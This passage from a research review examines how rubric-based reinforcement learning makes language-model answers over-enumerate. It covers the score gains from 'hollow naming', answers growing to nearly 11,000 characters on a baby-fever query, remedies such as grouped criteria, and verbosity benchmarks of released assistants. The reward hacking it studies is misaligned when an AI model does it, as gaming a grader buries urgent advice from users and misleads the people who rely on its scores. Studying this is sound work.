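| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reversal in medicine appeared with both judges, although DeepSeek's figure varied by about 13 points between runs. In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model, perhaps because users often want a fuller piece of writing. Rubric training also raised the smaller model's average across seven tests from 39.2 to 45.6. The evidence therefore supports the claim that rubric training worsens answers to medical questions, but not that it worsens all answers.

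The breadth of the training prompts may matter too. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train a larger, 32-billion-parameter model on ordinary chat prompts, and its score on hard Arena-Hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 68.6. When the researchers rewrote the prompts as narrower scenarios, with answer formats such as two or three sentences to prevent hedging through long answers, the score rose to 76.5. This fits the idea that a broad question leads to a rubric full of things that some reader might want. But the method also changed how the researchers wrote the criteria and chose the prompts, so the narrower prompts may not explain the whole gain.

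### How much depends on the judge

Nearly all the evidence that answers became worse comes from language models' judgments. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, and it agreed with them about as well as doctors typically agree with one another. But the experts labelled only whether answers met individual criteria. No people compared whole answers, and no one who might have asked the questions said which parts they needed.

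The judges' instructions also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues told the rubric-free judges to rate conciseness and relevance before giving an overall score, and to rank an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is reasonable, but it encourages judges to mark down the kind of answer that rubric training produces.

In *Eat Your Precision*, an experimental reward that generated extra criteria during training led to answers averaging 6,699 characters, nearly three times the starting length. These answers beat the starting model's only 14.3% of the time with the original judge instructions, but 65.2% of the time with instructions from a different study. The researchers left the standard coverage reward out of this comparison because of its low win rates, so it is unclear how much the second set of instructions would reverse its results.

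*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured a fall in appropriateness using criteria written by doctors, so the result does not depend on a judge's general preference between two answers. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. A language model still decided whether the answers met the criteria, so this evidence is only partly independent.

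The experiments also don't establish what caused the reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the shortage of absence-based criteria, but all their main runs used rubrics with the same kind of imbalance. To test this explanation, they suggest reweighting the kinds of criteria or adding targeted penalties, then training again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the reversal to adding up points. The whole-answer comparisons that showed the reversal used only Qwen models with at most eight billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

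## Experiments on the cause: length, missing penalties or added points

A four-billion-parameter model trained on an additive rubric reward answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters, or roughly 1,800 words. The reply failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. The first is that the advice should be urgent enough without being alarmist and should not bury the referral. The second is that the assistant should find out what it needs to know to tell whether this is an emergency, or else give advice for each likely situation.

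The same starting model, trained on the same checklists with the criteria grouped differently, wrote 5,277 characters and met both criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this pair as one of its clearest examples, so the contrast is sharper than usual. The study's main value is its design, which kept the prompts, criteria and training algorithm fixed in most runs and changed one thing at a time to see which changes undid the damage.

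### A higher score and worse answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, with a small model, Doubao-mini, as the training grader. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the results for coverage, using HealthBench's case-specific criteria, and for appropriateness, using a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on. Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. In the eight-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

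In a repeat of the smaller model's training, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

A single verdict on appropriateness is not very reliable. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that doctors applying these criteria disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the doctors was 0.62 on a scale where the average doctor scored 0.65. Random errors mostly cancel out over the 3,140 cases in the comparison, but a consistent bias against long answers would not.

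The researchers therefore tried other graders. With GPT-5.6-luna as the grader, appropriateness fell from 33.7 before training to 14.4 after. With Doubao-lite, a relative of the training grader, it fell from 78.0 to 69.8. Scores fell with all three graders, but the size of the fall depended heavily on the grader. These comparisons check only the measurement, because every reinforcement learning run with a rubric reward still used Doubao-mini for training. The study does not show what a better training grader would have done.

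### What the reward favoured before training

In the edit test described earlier, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Naming only the general topic did not raise it, so the grader was rewarding specific terms. Recommending an unwarranted, high-risk medical test changed the reward by 0.3 points, less than a harmless paraphrase did.

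If these effects simply add up, an answer that drops its most important advice and names one more condition gains about six points.

### Changes that left the damage in place

The next table shows what happened when the researchers kept the additive reward and changed something else. All figures are for the smaller model in medicine.

| Change | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
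|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive reward, no other change | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Criteria reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Strong penalty for drifting | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Halving the maximum length from 8,192 tokens to 4,096 made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. This is good evidence that length was not the answers' only problem. Under the tighter limit, the model seems to have written the same kind of answer in fewer words, as expected if the grader rewards items and the extra words are a by-product.

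This control is weak because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's. Among the rubric rewards tested on the smaller model in medicine, only those that produced answers of fewer than 5,000 characters averaged above 45 for appropriateness. Longer answers did not always score lower, since one of the grouped rewards produced answers of 9,200 characters that scored 43.1, while answers of 6,800 characters scored 27.1. But no experiment cut the additive model's answers to the starting model's length while keeping everything else the same.

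To test whether the rubric's weights were the problem, the researchers tripled the weight of the 13.5% of criteria tagged as critical, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave a negative weight to the few that asked for needless tests. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3. The head-injury example predicts this result, because however heavily the decision is weighted, a short answer that contains it can't outscore a long answer that also contains it.

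The penalty for drifting restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. At the moderate setting, the model still wrote four times as much as before.

The remaining possible cause is the training data. RubricHub comes with example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on these without reinforcement learning. Appropriateness rose to 66.3. The prompts and rubrics are therefore not harmful in themselves, and neither is a mild preference for answers that score well on the rubrics. This comparison is looser than the others because the model imitated finished answers instead of searching for its own, and those answers covered all four subjects in the study. The fine-tuning also lowered the larger model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the advanced science test, by 12 points.

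### Grouping criteria so that they must hold together

The researchers then changed how the verdicts turn into a reward. They sorted each prompt's criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it. Let *qᵢ* be 1 if the answer complies with criterion *i* and 0 if it does not. For a group *k*, let *Gₖ* be the product of its *qᵢ*, which is 1 only if all of them are 1, and let *Wₖ* be the total weight of its criteria, ignoring minus signs. With *K* groups, the reward is

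$$R = \frac{W_1 G_1 + W_2 G_2 + \dots + W_K G_K}{W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_K}$$

If *pⱼ* is the probability of meeting criterion *j*, and the criteria are independent, then raising the probability of criterion *i* in group *k* increases the average reward at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{W_1 + \dots + W_K} \times \text{the product of } p_j \text{ for every other criterion in the group}$$

Suppose four equally weighted criteria share a group worth 40% of the reward, and training could raise the chance of meeting one of them, a reminder to drink fluids, from 40% to 70%. An additive reward would rise by 0.03 whatever else the answer contained. The grouped reward would rise by only 0.003 if the model met each of the other three criteria 30% of the time, but by 0.087 if it met each of them 90% of the time. Under the grouped reward, the reminder therefore adds very little unless the answer is likely to meet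 the other criteria too.

The simplest version keeps the wording of every criterion and tells the grader that all the criteria in a group must hold. The full version, which the study calls ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending with a failure clause, which voids the group if its condition is met, whatever else the answer contains. A third option replaces the arithmetic with a single score from 1 to 10, which the grader gives after reading the whole checklist, as in the best version of Gunjal and colleagues' method.

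The table shows how each reward responded to the edits before training, followed by the results after training.

| Reward | Naming an item | Adding a needless test | Deleting the key advice | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | +7.3 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Grouped, same wording | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One holistic score | +1.4 | −4.5 | −1.2 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
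| Grouped, with failure clauses | +2.2 | −5.8 | −2.2 | 36.8 | 35.0 |

All three alternatives recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness, and none lost coverage. The grouped version with the original wording is the most informative because it uses the same criteria as the additive reward. Its gain must come from how the verdicts were combined, or from the grader judging the same words differently when it read them as a group.

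The evidence for failure clauses is weaker. Removing them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a gap no bigger than the variation between training runs, and the removal covered only clauses with certain phrasings. GPT-5.6-luna also ranked the three alternatives in the opposite order, with the plain grouping highest. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score only slightly under every reward, which is odd for a method designed to protect the key decision. The starting model's answers may already have failed most groups, leaving little room for the deletion to lower the score.

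Grouping looked best with a moderate penalty for drifting. Under that penalty, the grouped reward with failure clauses scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, with answers of 4,900 characters. The additive reward scored 27.9 and 27.7, with answers of 12,300 characters. Under the strong penalty, the advantage shrank to 4.3 points, just short of the five-point threshold the researchers had set in advance.

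### How other studies treat the sum

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) had already made the same diagnosis, objecting that a weighted sum lets an answer make up for failing essential criteria by doing well on additional ones. Its reward falls to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

Strict rules of this kind don't always help. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* also changed only the aggregation. It marked which criteria depend on others and reduced the credit for a criterion when the one it depends on was probably unmet. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the score on a set of HealthBench prompts from 56.7 with a plain sum to 62.9. A version that removed the credit entirely scored only 54.6. These are rubric scores, so they show that aggregation affects training but don't measure whether the answers contained less surplus.

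Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, tried four ways of weighting and combining them, and checked how often the totals picked the better of two answers. With one grader, accuracy ranged only from 72.2% to 73.2%. But those answers already existed, and no model had learned to exploit the totals. Two rewards can rank ordinary answers in nearly the same order and still differ by seven points on whether to add a bare mention, and training acts on that difference.

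### Medicine fell furthest, and writing improved

The researchers compared subjects on four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, includes only helpful material without repetition, and separates what is known from what is uncertain. The first two columns of figures show how the average score on these criteria changed with training. The last two show how the additive reward changed when the researchers edited the starting model's answers.

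| Subject | Change after additive training | Change after grouped training | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding real substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* infers that an additive reward can make answers worse in two ways. One is hollow naming, in which the model mentions an item without elaborating. This scores well in medicine, where many criteria accept a mention, but earns no points in science.

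The other route is to add correct, relevant material that the user did not ask for. This is the plainest form of over-enumeration, and the reward favoured it in every subject. The study describes this as material that no criterion required, but an additive reward can rise only when the grader accepts another criterion. Some of the material must therefore have met criteria by accident or led the grader to accept them wrongly. Adding it also lowered the pass rate on the criterion for helpful, non-repetitive material, by 25 percentage points in medicine and by 32 to 38 elsewhere.

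The science results show how an answer can improve and over-enumerate at once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comparing whole answers without a rubric, preferred the additively trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons. Yet it passed at most 1% of the answers it had preferred on the criterion for helpful, non-repetitive material, compared with 35% to 42% of the starting model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete, which outweighed the clutter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not for GPT-5.6-luna. Users might agree with either judge, depending on how much they want to read.

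Writing is the exception, and the researchers do not explain why. Writing models may work new material into a piece instead of adding it at the end. To test whether position affects the reward, the researchers inserted similar amounts of material in the middle or at the end of an answer. In medicine, the reward rose by 40.3 points when the material was in the middle and 41.4 when it was at the end, although only 35 prompts allowed a fair comparison. Position also made little difference to the reward in the other subjects. Another possibility is that people reading these pieces want more material, in which case the additions aren't surplus.

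The subjects also differ in their rubrics. Science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the others average 27 to 32, all with positive weights. With only four subjects, nobody can separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the rubric. Grouping the original criteria recovered the whole loss in dialogue but only 2.6 points in science, where the full rewrite recovered 7.5 on average. The claim that aggregation alone changes the result is therefore strongest in medicine and dialogue.

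### Weighing the missing penalties

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributed a similar reversal to the shortage of criteria against errors and unneeded material. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes that explanation. Grouping the same criteria, without adding any penalties for unneeded material, raised appropriateness in medicine by 8.9 points, so missing penalties can't explain the whole loss.

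However, an experiment in the study's appendix supports the other side. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address what was asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They then trained the model again under three of the rewards.

| Reward | Appropriateness without the added criterion | Appropriateness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 34.2 |
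| Grouped, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

When the reward was still a sum, the added criterion recovered 8.2 points, about as much as grouping the original criteria did. It helped nearly as much under the other two rewards, which suggests that the two remedies fix partly different faults. Coverage did not fall. The study sets this result aside because the criterion measures almost the same thing as the doctors' criteria, so training on it is close to training for the test. That is a reasonable objection to treating this as a fair comparison of methods. But the result still counts against the claim that only aggregation matters, since a developer who wants focused answers can reward them directly.

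The faults that remained with the grouped reward also point to missing penalties as a cause. The model trained with it wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters, more than three times as long as the starting model's, and scored 17 points lower on appropriateness. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the grouped model's medical answers to the starting model's in about two thirds of decided comparisons, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model's in 80%.

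The study attributes the remaining length to the reward still adding up points across groups, so that adding material for another group raises the score. If that were the main reason, removing the addition should mostly fix the problem. The researchers tested two versions without it. One merged the whole rubric into a single group with one yes-or-no verdict, and its answers averaged 9,600 characters and scored 36.9. The other used a single holistic score, and its answers averaged 10,700 characters and scored 36.7. Neither did noticeably better than using several groups. This is not conclusive, because a grader reading a checklist may tally it informally, and the single-group version often gave the model no signal to learn from. Still, the answers more likely stayed long because every version required the same long list of contents.

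The head-injury example shows why. If the decision, the three useful points and the twelve easy mentions are in one group, the mentions earn nothing without the decision. But the short answer, with the decision and the useful points, also earns nothing because it lacks the mentions, while the sixteen-item answer still earns 0.80. Grouping stops a model from making up for a missed decision with easy extras, but not from supplying both.

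The published failure clauses mostly penalize omissions, though they could also have penalized extras. For the patient who asked what might be causing neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, an answer fails under the four groups if it leaves out advice to avoid eating and drinking, the mechanism linking the two pains, CT scans of both regions, or a closing summary of the safety message. An answer doesn't fail under any of the groups for including something the patient did not need.

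*Eat Your Precision* tested penalties more directly, on a different model and with a different measure. Training with the standard additive reward produced medical answers that beat the starting model's only 3.1% of the time. Giving more weight to the existing absence-based criteria raised this to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria instead, one against unneeded material and one against errors, raised it to 4.3%. Answers stayed above 8,000 characters in both cases.

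These results seem to contradict the 8.2-point gain from one added criterion, but the criteria's weights may explain part of the difference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the new criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the rubric's total weight, while two ordinary criteria among about thirty would carry much less. The measures also differ, since a model's answers can become more appropriate and still lose most comparisons with the starting model's answers.

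A penalty that grows with the amount of surplus did far better. When the reward in *Eat Your Precision* also counted the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, answers shrank to 3,533 characters and won 68.0% of comparisons, while coverage fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%. The main version combined this share with coverage in an F-measure. With a simple average instead, 55.3% of sentences were necessary and correct, compared with 53.2% for the F-measure and 25.5% for the standard reward, but coverage was lower, at 26.2%.

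So a summed score can produce focused answers if one of its terms gets worse with each unneeded sentence. A checklist of contents has no such term, and a single yes-or-no criterion supplies only a weak one, because the tenth surplus item is penalized no more than the first. Neither study tested whether combining a per-sentence penalty with grouped criteria can bring a trained model back to the appropriateness it had before training.

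## Measurements of released assistants

Training experiments show what a reward can do to a small research model, but not how much the assistants people use every day over-enumerate. Measuring that requires a standard for how much an answer should contain, and one natural standard is what people include when they answer the same question.

### How people decide what to add

Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, gave people short stories that ended in a yes-or-no question. In one, the participant tends bar at a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks for iced tea. A plain "no" would answer the question, but the most common kind of reply from the 158 participants also offered the closest substitute, here the iced coffee, and no other drink. So people volunteer information that wasn't requested,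 but they are selective about what they add.

A second experiment, with 119 participants, tested how people choose which options to offer. Each story had two versions, with the same list of options but a different reason for asking. Participants offered different options in the two versions, which suggests that they chose what would serve the asker's purpose and not just what most resembled the missing item.

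The researchers then gave the same stories to language models. The table compares people with GPT-3 in the second experiment.

| Who replied | Offered only the best option for the purpose | Listed every option |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-3 without help | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-3 with an explanation of how to choose | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-3 with a sample question and answer | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-3 with both | 45% | 9% |

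Another third of people's replies offered a partial selection of the relevant options.

The model results are outdated, since this version of GPT-3 dates from 2022. The method is still useful because it counts the options in a reply rather than the words, so it measures over-enumeration separately from length. One sample answer stopped the listing, so the model could probably already identify the best option but did not limit itself to it by default.

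The comparison with people is not entirely fair. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to type every word, while a longer reply takes a model no effort. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the difference.

### Questions that need only a few words

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested 76 newer models on YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. Sixty of the prompts are unclear, such as "help" or a bare number, 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or a single command. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that was still correct, clear and sufficient. If *L* is the length of a model's reply in characters and *B* is the length of this minimal reply, the excess is

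$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

A model's overall score is the average of its median excess on the three kinds of prompt. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Unclear prompt | Single fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
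| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Some of this excess is harmless. The minimal answer to "Which planet is the largest?" is "Jupiter". The full sentence "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has an excess of 43 characters but no surplus item. Medians of about 50 therefore suggest that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually answered factual questions in one plain sentence. An excess of 303 is enough for several more facts. DeepSeek V3.2 answered the Jupiter question with the planet's diameter, mass, composition and giant storm, then named Jupiter again. The added facts are over-enumeration, but the score also includes the characters used to repeat the answer.

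Several leading models wrote the most excess text when the prompt was unclear. When the whole message was "42", Gemini 3 Flash mentioned Douglas Adams's joke about the meaning of life, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow, a baseball player's shirt number and the computer code for an asterisk, among other things. Its answer is an extreme form of the hedge in the watch example, since a bare number has many possible readings. GPT-5.2 mentioned only the Adams joke and asked for context.

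YapBench has several limits as a measure of over-enumeration. The researchers did not check whether replies were correct, because they considered the questions trivial for these models, so a short wrong reply would score well. They sent the prompts without a system prompt, the instructions that a company gives its assistant, so the same models may behave differently in a consumer app. Each prompt was a single message, so the test can't measure whether answers grow longer over a conversation. Above all, it leaves out requests for advice, where it is much harder to agree on which items a reader needs.

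The results give little support to the idea that assistants have steadily become wordier. Among 57 models with known release dates, newer ones had slightly more excess, but the correlation was only 0.21. Release date would account for about 4% of the variation, and with so few models, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The newest models tested are from the end of 2025, and their developers have replaced them several times since.

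### Doctors' answers and models' answers

For *WHBench* (2026), Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar had four to six clinicians independently answer each of 47 questions about women's health. The clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers were 200 to 500 words long.

The models' answers could be several times as long as a doctor's and still omit something useful. One criterion required an answer to include follow-up monitoring and alternatives to the main recommendation. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 22 models overall, met it in 65.2% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

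The gap in length is only rough evidence that the models include unnecessary material. The figure for models is an approximate range, and nobody checked which of their sentences a patient could do without. The clinicians were also writing reference answers for a study, and might well have explained more to a worried patient in person.

Doctors can score lower than models on a test graded with rubrics. HealthBench Professional contains 525 requests from clinicians. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) cites OpenAI's reference scores of 43.7 for answers written by doctors, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. The models may have given better answers, but doctors may also leave out items that a rubric rewards, either because the reader already knows them or because writing them takes time.

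### OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench

OpenAI has estimated how much its medical tests reward length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line relating score to length. It now reports scores with this effect removed. If *S* is the original score out of 100 and *L* is the average length in characters, the adjusted score is

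$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = S - k\,\frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

A 2,000-character answer keeps its score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them, at a rate *k* that depends on the test.

| Test | *k* (points per 500 characters) | GPT-5.5 Instant's original score | *k* as a share of the points it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 50.9 | 6.1% |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 21.3 | 5.0% |
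| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 40.7 | 2.5% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 94.6 | 3.7% |

The adjustment can change how models compare. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8 with answers averaging 2,208 characters, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9 with answers averaging 1,724. GPT-5.1 Instant's answers are 208 characters over the neutral length, so it loses 2.99 × 208/500, or 1.2 points. GPT-5.3 Instant's answers are 276 characters under, so it gains 1.7 points. Both adjusted scores are 49.6, which removes GPT-5.1 Instant's 2.9-point lead.

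*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also compared scores across verbosity settings and found nearly the same effect. Scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters on a scale where the maximum is 1, equivalent to 2.9 points per 500 characters on HealthBench's scale.

The rate for HealthBench Consensus is a fifteenth of the rate for HealthBench. Doctors agreed on the Consensus criteria, many of which concern a single decision, such as whether to send someone to emergency care. Once an answer gets that decision right, adding more items should not help.

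A simpler reason is that models already score about 95 on this test, so longer answers can raise the score very little. The last column of the table adjusts for this by dividing each rate by the points that GPT-5.5 Instant missed. After this adjustment, Consensus falls between the other tests, so its low original rate is weak evidence that longer answers help unusually little in meeting its criteria.

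Even with a small positive rate, more text is not always safe. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores on doctors' criteria of this kind halved as medical answers grew almost fourfold. OpenAI's line describes ordinary differences in verbosity and may not hold for increases that large.

### Why a length penalty leaves room for lists

The adjustment applies the same penalty to every character, whether or not the reader needs it. Padding therefore lowers the score, but a briefly worded item can still be worth including.

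Suppose that mentioning a symptom takes 60 characters and earns 5 points if the rubric includes it. At HealthBench's penalty rate, those characters lower the score by 0.36 points. A model without access to the rubric therefore gains on average by mentioning any such symptom that has more than about a 7% chance of being on it. At the rate for HealthBench Professional, the threshold is about 3.5%. Without a penalty, any chance above zero would be enough, so the penalty removes the incentive to list the least likely symptoms but not the others.

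The choice of rate also matters when researchers reuse the length adjustment. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes a pipeline for training medical models. The pipeline raised the HealthBench score of Apertus-70B, an open model, by 10.0 points and lengthened its average answer from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. Deducting 1.47 points per 500 characters reduced the gain to 4.6 points.

But 1.47 is OpenAI's rate for HealthBench Professional. Its rate for HealthBench itself would subtract 10.8 points for the extra 1,810 characters, which is more than the whole gain. The study used a different grader from OpenAI's, so both rates may be inexact here. Still, the same answers could look much better or slightly worse than the original model's depending on the rate, which was estimated from other models.

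### How developers respond to the score

MDIA, Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system for answering medical questions, shows what a length penalty can change. It passes each question through a series of steps built on Google's Gemini models. One version wrote answers averaging 4,383 characters and scored 61.7 on HealthBench Professional. For a later version, the developers told the final steps to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler and introductions but no content, keeping every dose, warning sign and possible diagnosis. The average fell to 2,789 characters and the score rose to 62.7.

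The score rose by only 1.1 points, less than the smaller length penalty alone would produce. Cruz and Rey-Blanco say that the grading deducts 1.47 points per 500 characters, so cutting 1,594 characters should have added 4.7 points. The difference implies that the answers lost about 3.6 points on the criteria themselves. The cuts apparently removed some content that the rubrics rewarded, despite the rule.

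With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the shorter version scored 65.9 and the longer one 67.7, although a footnote reverses the two scores. The rise under the main grader is also well within the margin of error, since the standard error is about 2.3 points.

The rule itself targets padding, so an assistant that follows it perfectly will write the same list in fewer words.

In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a medical model they built by repeatedly testing it, finding its faults and creating new training examples to fix them. On HealthBench, the model lost most of its points by leaving out things that the rubrics required, and few through penalties. The developers therefore trained it on new examples that targeted these omissions.

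| Version | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench Hard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3 | 22.2 | |
| First round | 60.1 | 33.2 | Reverted |
| Second round | 63.4 | 37.2 | Kept |
| Released model | 66.2 | 36.8 | Released |

The first round raised both averages by about ten points, but the developers rejected it because some answers had become much worse. In the group that declined, scores fell by 25 points on HealthBench Professional and 51 on HealthBench Hard. This group was selected for declining, so the size of the fall doesn't show how common the damage was. For the second round, the developers removed boilerplate that resembled a medical chart template, added cleaner examples and shortened the training. The averages then rose further.

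In this documented case, a developer used missed rubric points to decide what a model should learn. The case also shows that people can catch some of the damage by looking beyond the average. But the developers judged each round by rubric scores, which mostly reward inclusion, so they could easily have missed additions that were true but unnecessary.

### Fewer caveats and shorter answers

In March 2026, OpenAI responded to complaints from users by announcing an update to ChatGPT with fewer unnecessary refusals, caveats and moralizing introductions (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). The company acknowledged that earlier answers based on web searches could contain long lists of links or loosely connected information, and said the new model was better at putting the most important information first.

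An answer can lose padding and still gain items, as one of OpenAI's own examples shows. A user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant's answer begins with a reassurance that the user is not broken, then gives six numbered points. GPT-5.3 Instant's answer drops the reassurance, which OpenAI presents as the improvement, but gives nine points. Some readers may want all nine explanations, but the newer answer is not very selective.

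OpenAI's later HealthBench results, from the GPT-5.5 Instant card and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), are averages over thousands of conversations, so they are better evidence of a model's usual behaviour than a single example.

| Model | Characters per answer | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
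| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |

GPT-5.3 Instant's answers were 20% shorter than its predecessor's, and its original score was 3.6 points lower. The shorter length alone would be expected to lower the score by about 2.5 points. A company that judged the update by the original score would have concluded that the model had become clearly worse, even though users had asked for much of the change.

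GPT-5.6 Sol avoided that trade-off. It wrote the shortest answers in the table and had the highest score even before the adjustment. A more capable model can evidently meet more of a rubric's criteria in less space. Its answers could still contain as many surplus items, because HealthBench doesn't count them. On HealthBench Professional, its answers were slightly longer than GPT-5.5 Instant's (2,894 characters against 2,775), and its score before the adjustment was almost 16 points higher.

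The trend towards shorter answers has continued. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes the model as more concise by default. OpenAI also suggests that developers revisit prompts that ask for concision, presumably because instructions written for a wordier model could now make answers too short.

### Why released models do not reveal the cause

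Borisov and colleagues consider their results consistent with preference training that rewards answers for looking thorough, but other explanations also fit. Earlier research they cite found that models tend to write more when they are less certain. Companies also change the pretraining text, example answers, rewards and standing instructions between releases, and seldom publish the details. Any of these could cause a difference between two released models.

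OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with human feedback, yet the model had the lowest average excess of all 76 models on YapBench. This is evidence against the simplest version of the preference explanation. Preference training therefore doesn't always produce long answers to short questions, though it may with some raters or reward models.

Behaviour can also change a great deal while the training stays the same. Some models have an optional reasoning mode that works through a problem before replying. Turning it on tripled Qwen-Plus's average excess length on YapBench, from 267 to 800 characters, but halved DeepSeek V3.2's, from 426 to 215. These figures exclude the reasoning itself. In the café experiments, GPT-3 listed every option in 42% of its replies, but never did so when given one sample answer.

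Comparing two versions of a model can identify the cause of a difference only if the developer changed one thing between them. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that an older version of GPT-3 offered no alternative in up to half of its replies under some prompts, while the version in their main results always offered at least one. OpenAI probably changed something between the two releases that made the model volunteer more, but we can't tell from the replies whether it was a new reward, new examples or both.

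OpenAI's verbosity runs are closer to an experiment because they change a setting and keep the model fixed. They are good evidence that HealthBench's scoring favours longer answers. That could explain why a released assistant over-enumerates only if its developer trained it on a similar score, and companies rarely disclose the rewards they use in training.

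## Experiments with readers: what surplus information costs

Surplus items in an answer take time to read. They may also hide the main point, lead to a worse decision or make the answer seem more reliable than it is. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, and much of the strongest evidence comes from studies of drug advertisements and shops rather than AI assistants.

### Time and understanding

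Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a parent would need seven or eight minutes just to read the 1,800-word reply about a baby's fever. A parent who skims it saves time but may miss the advice on when to seek care.

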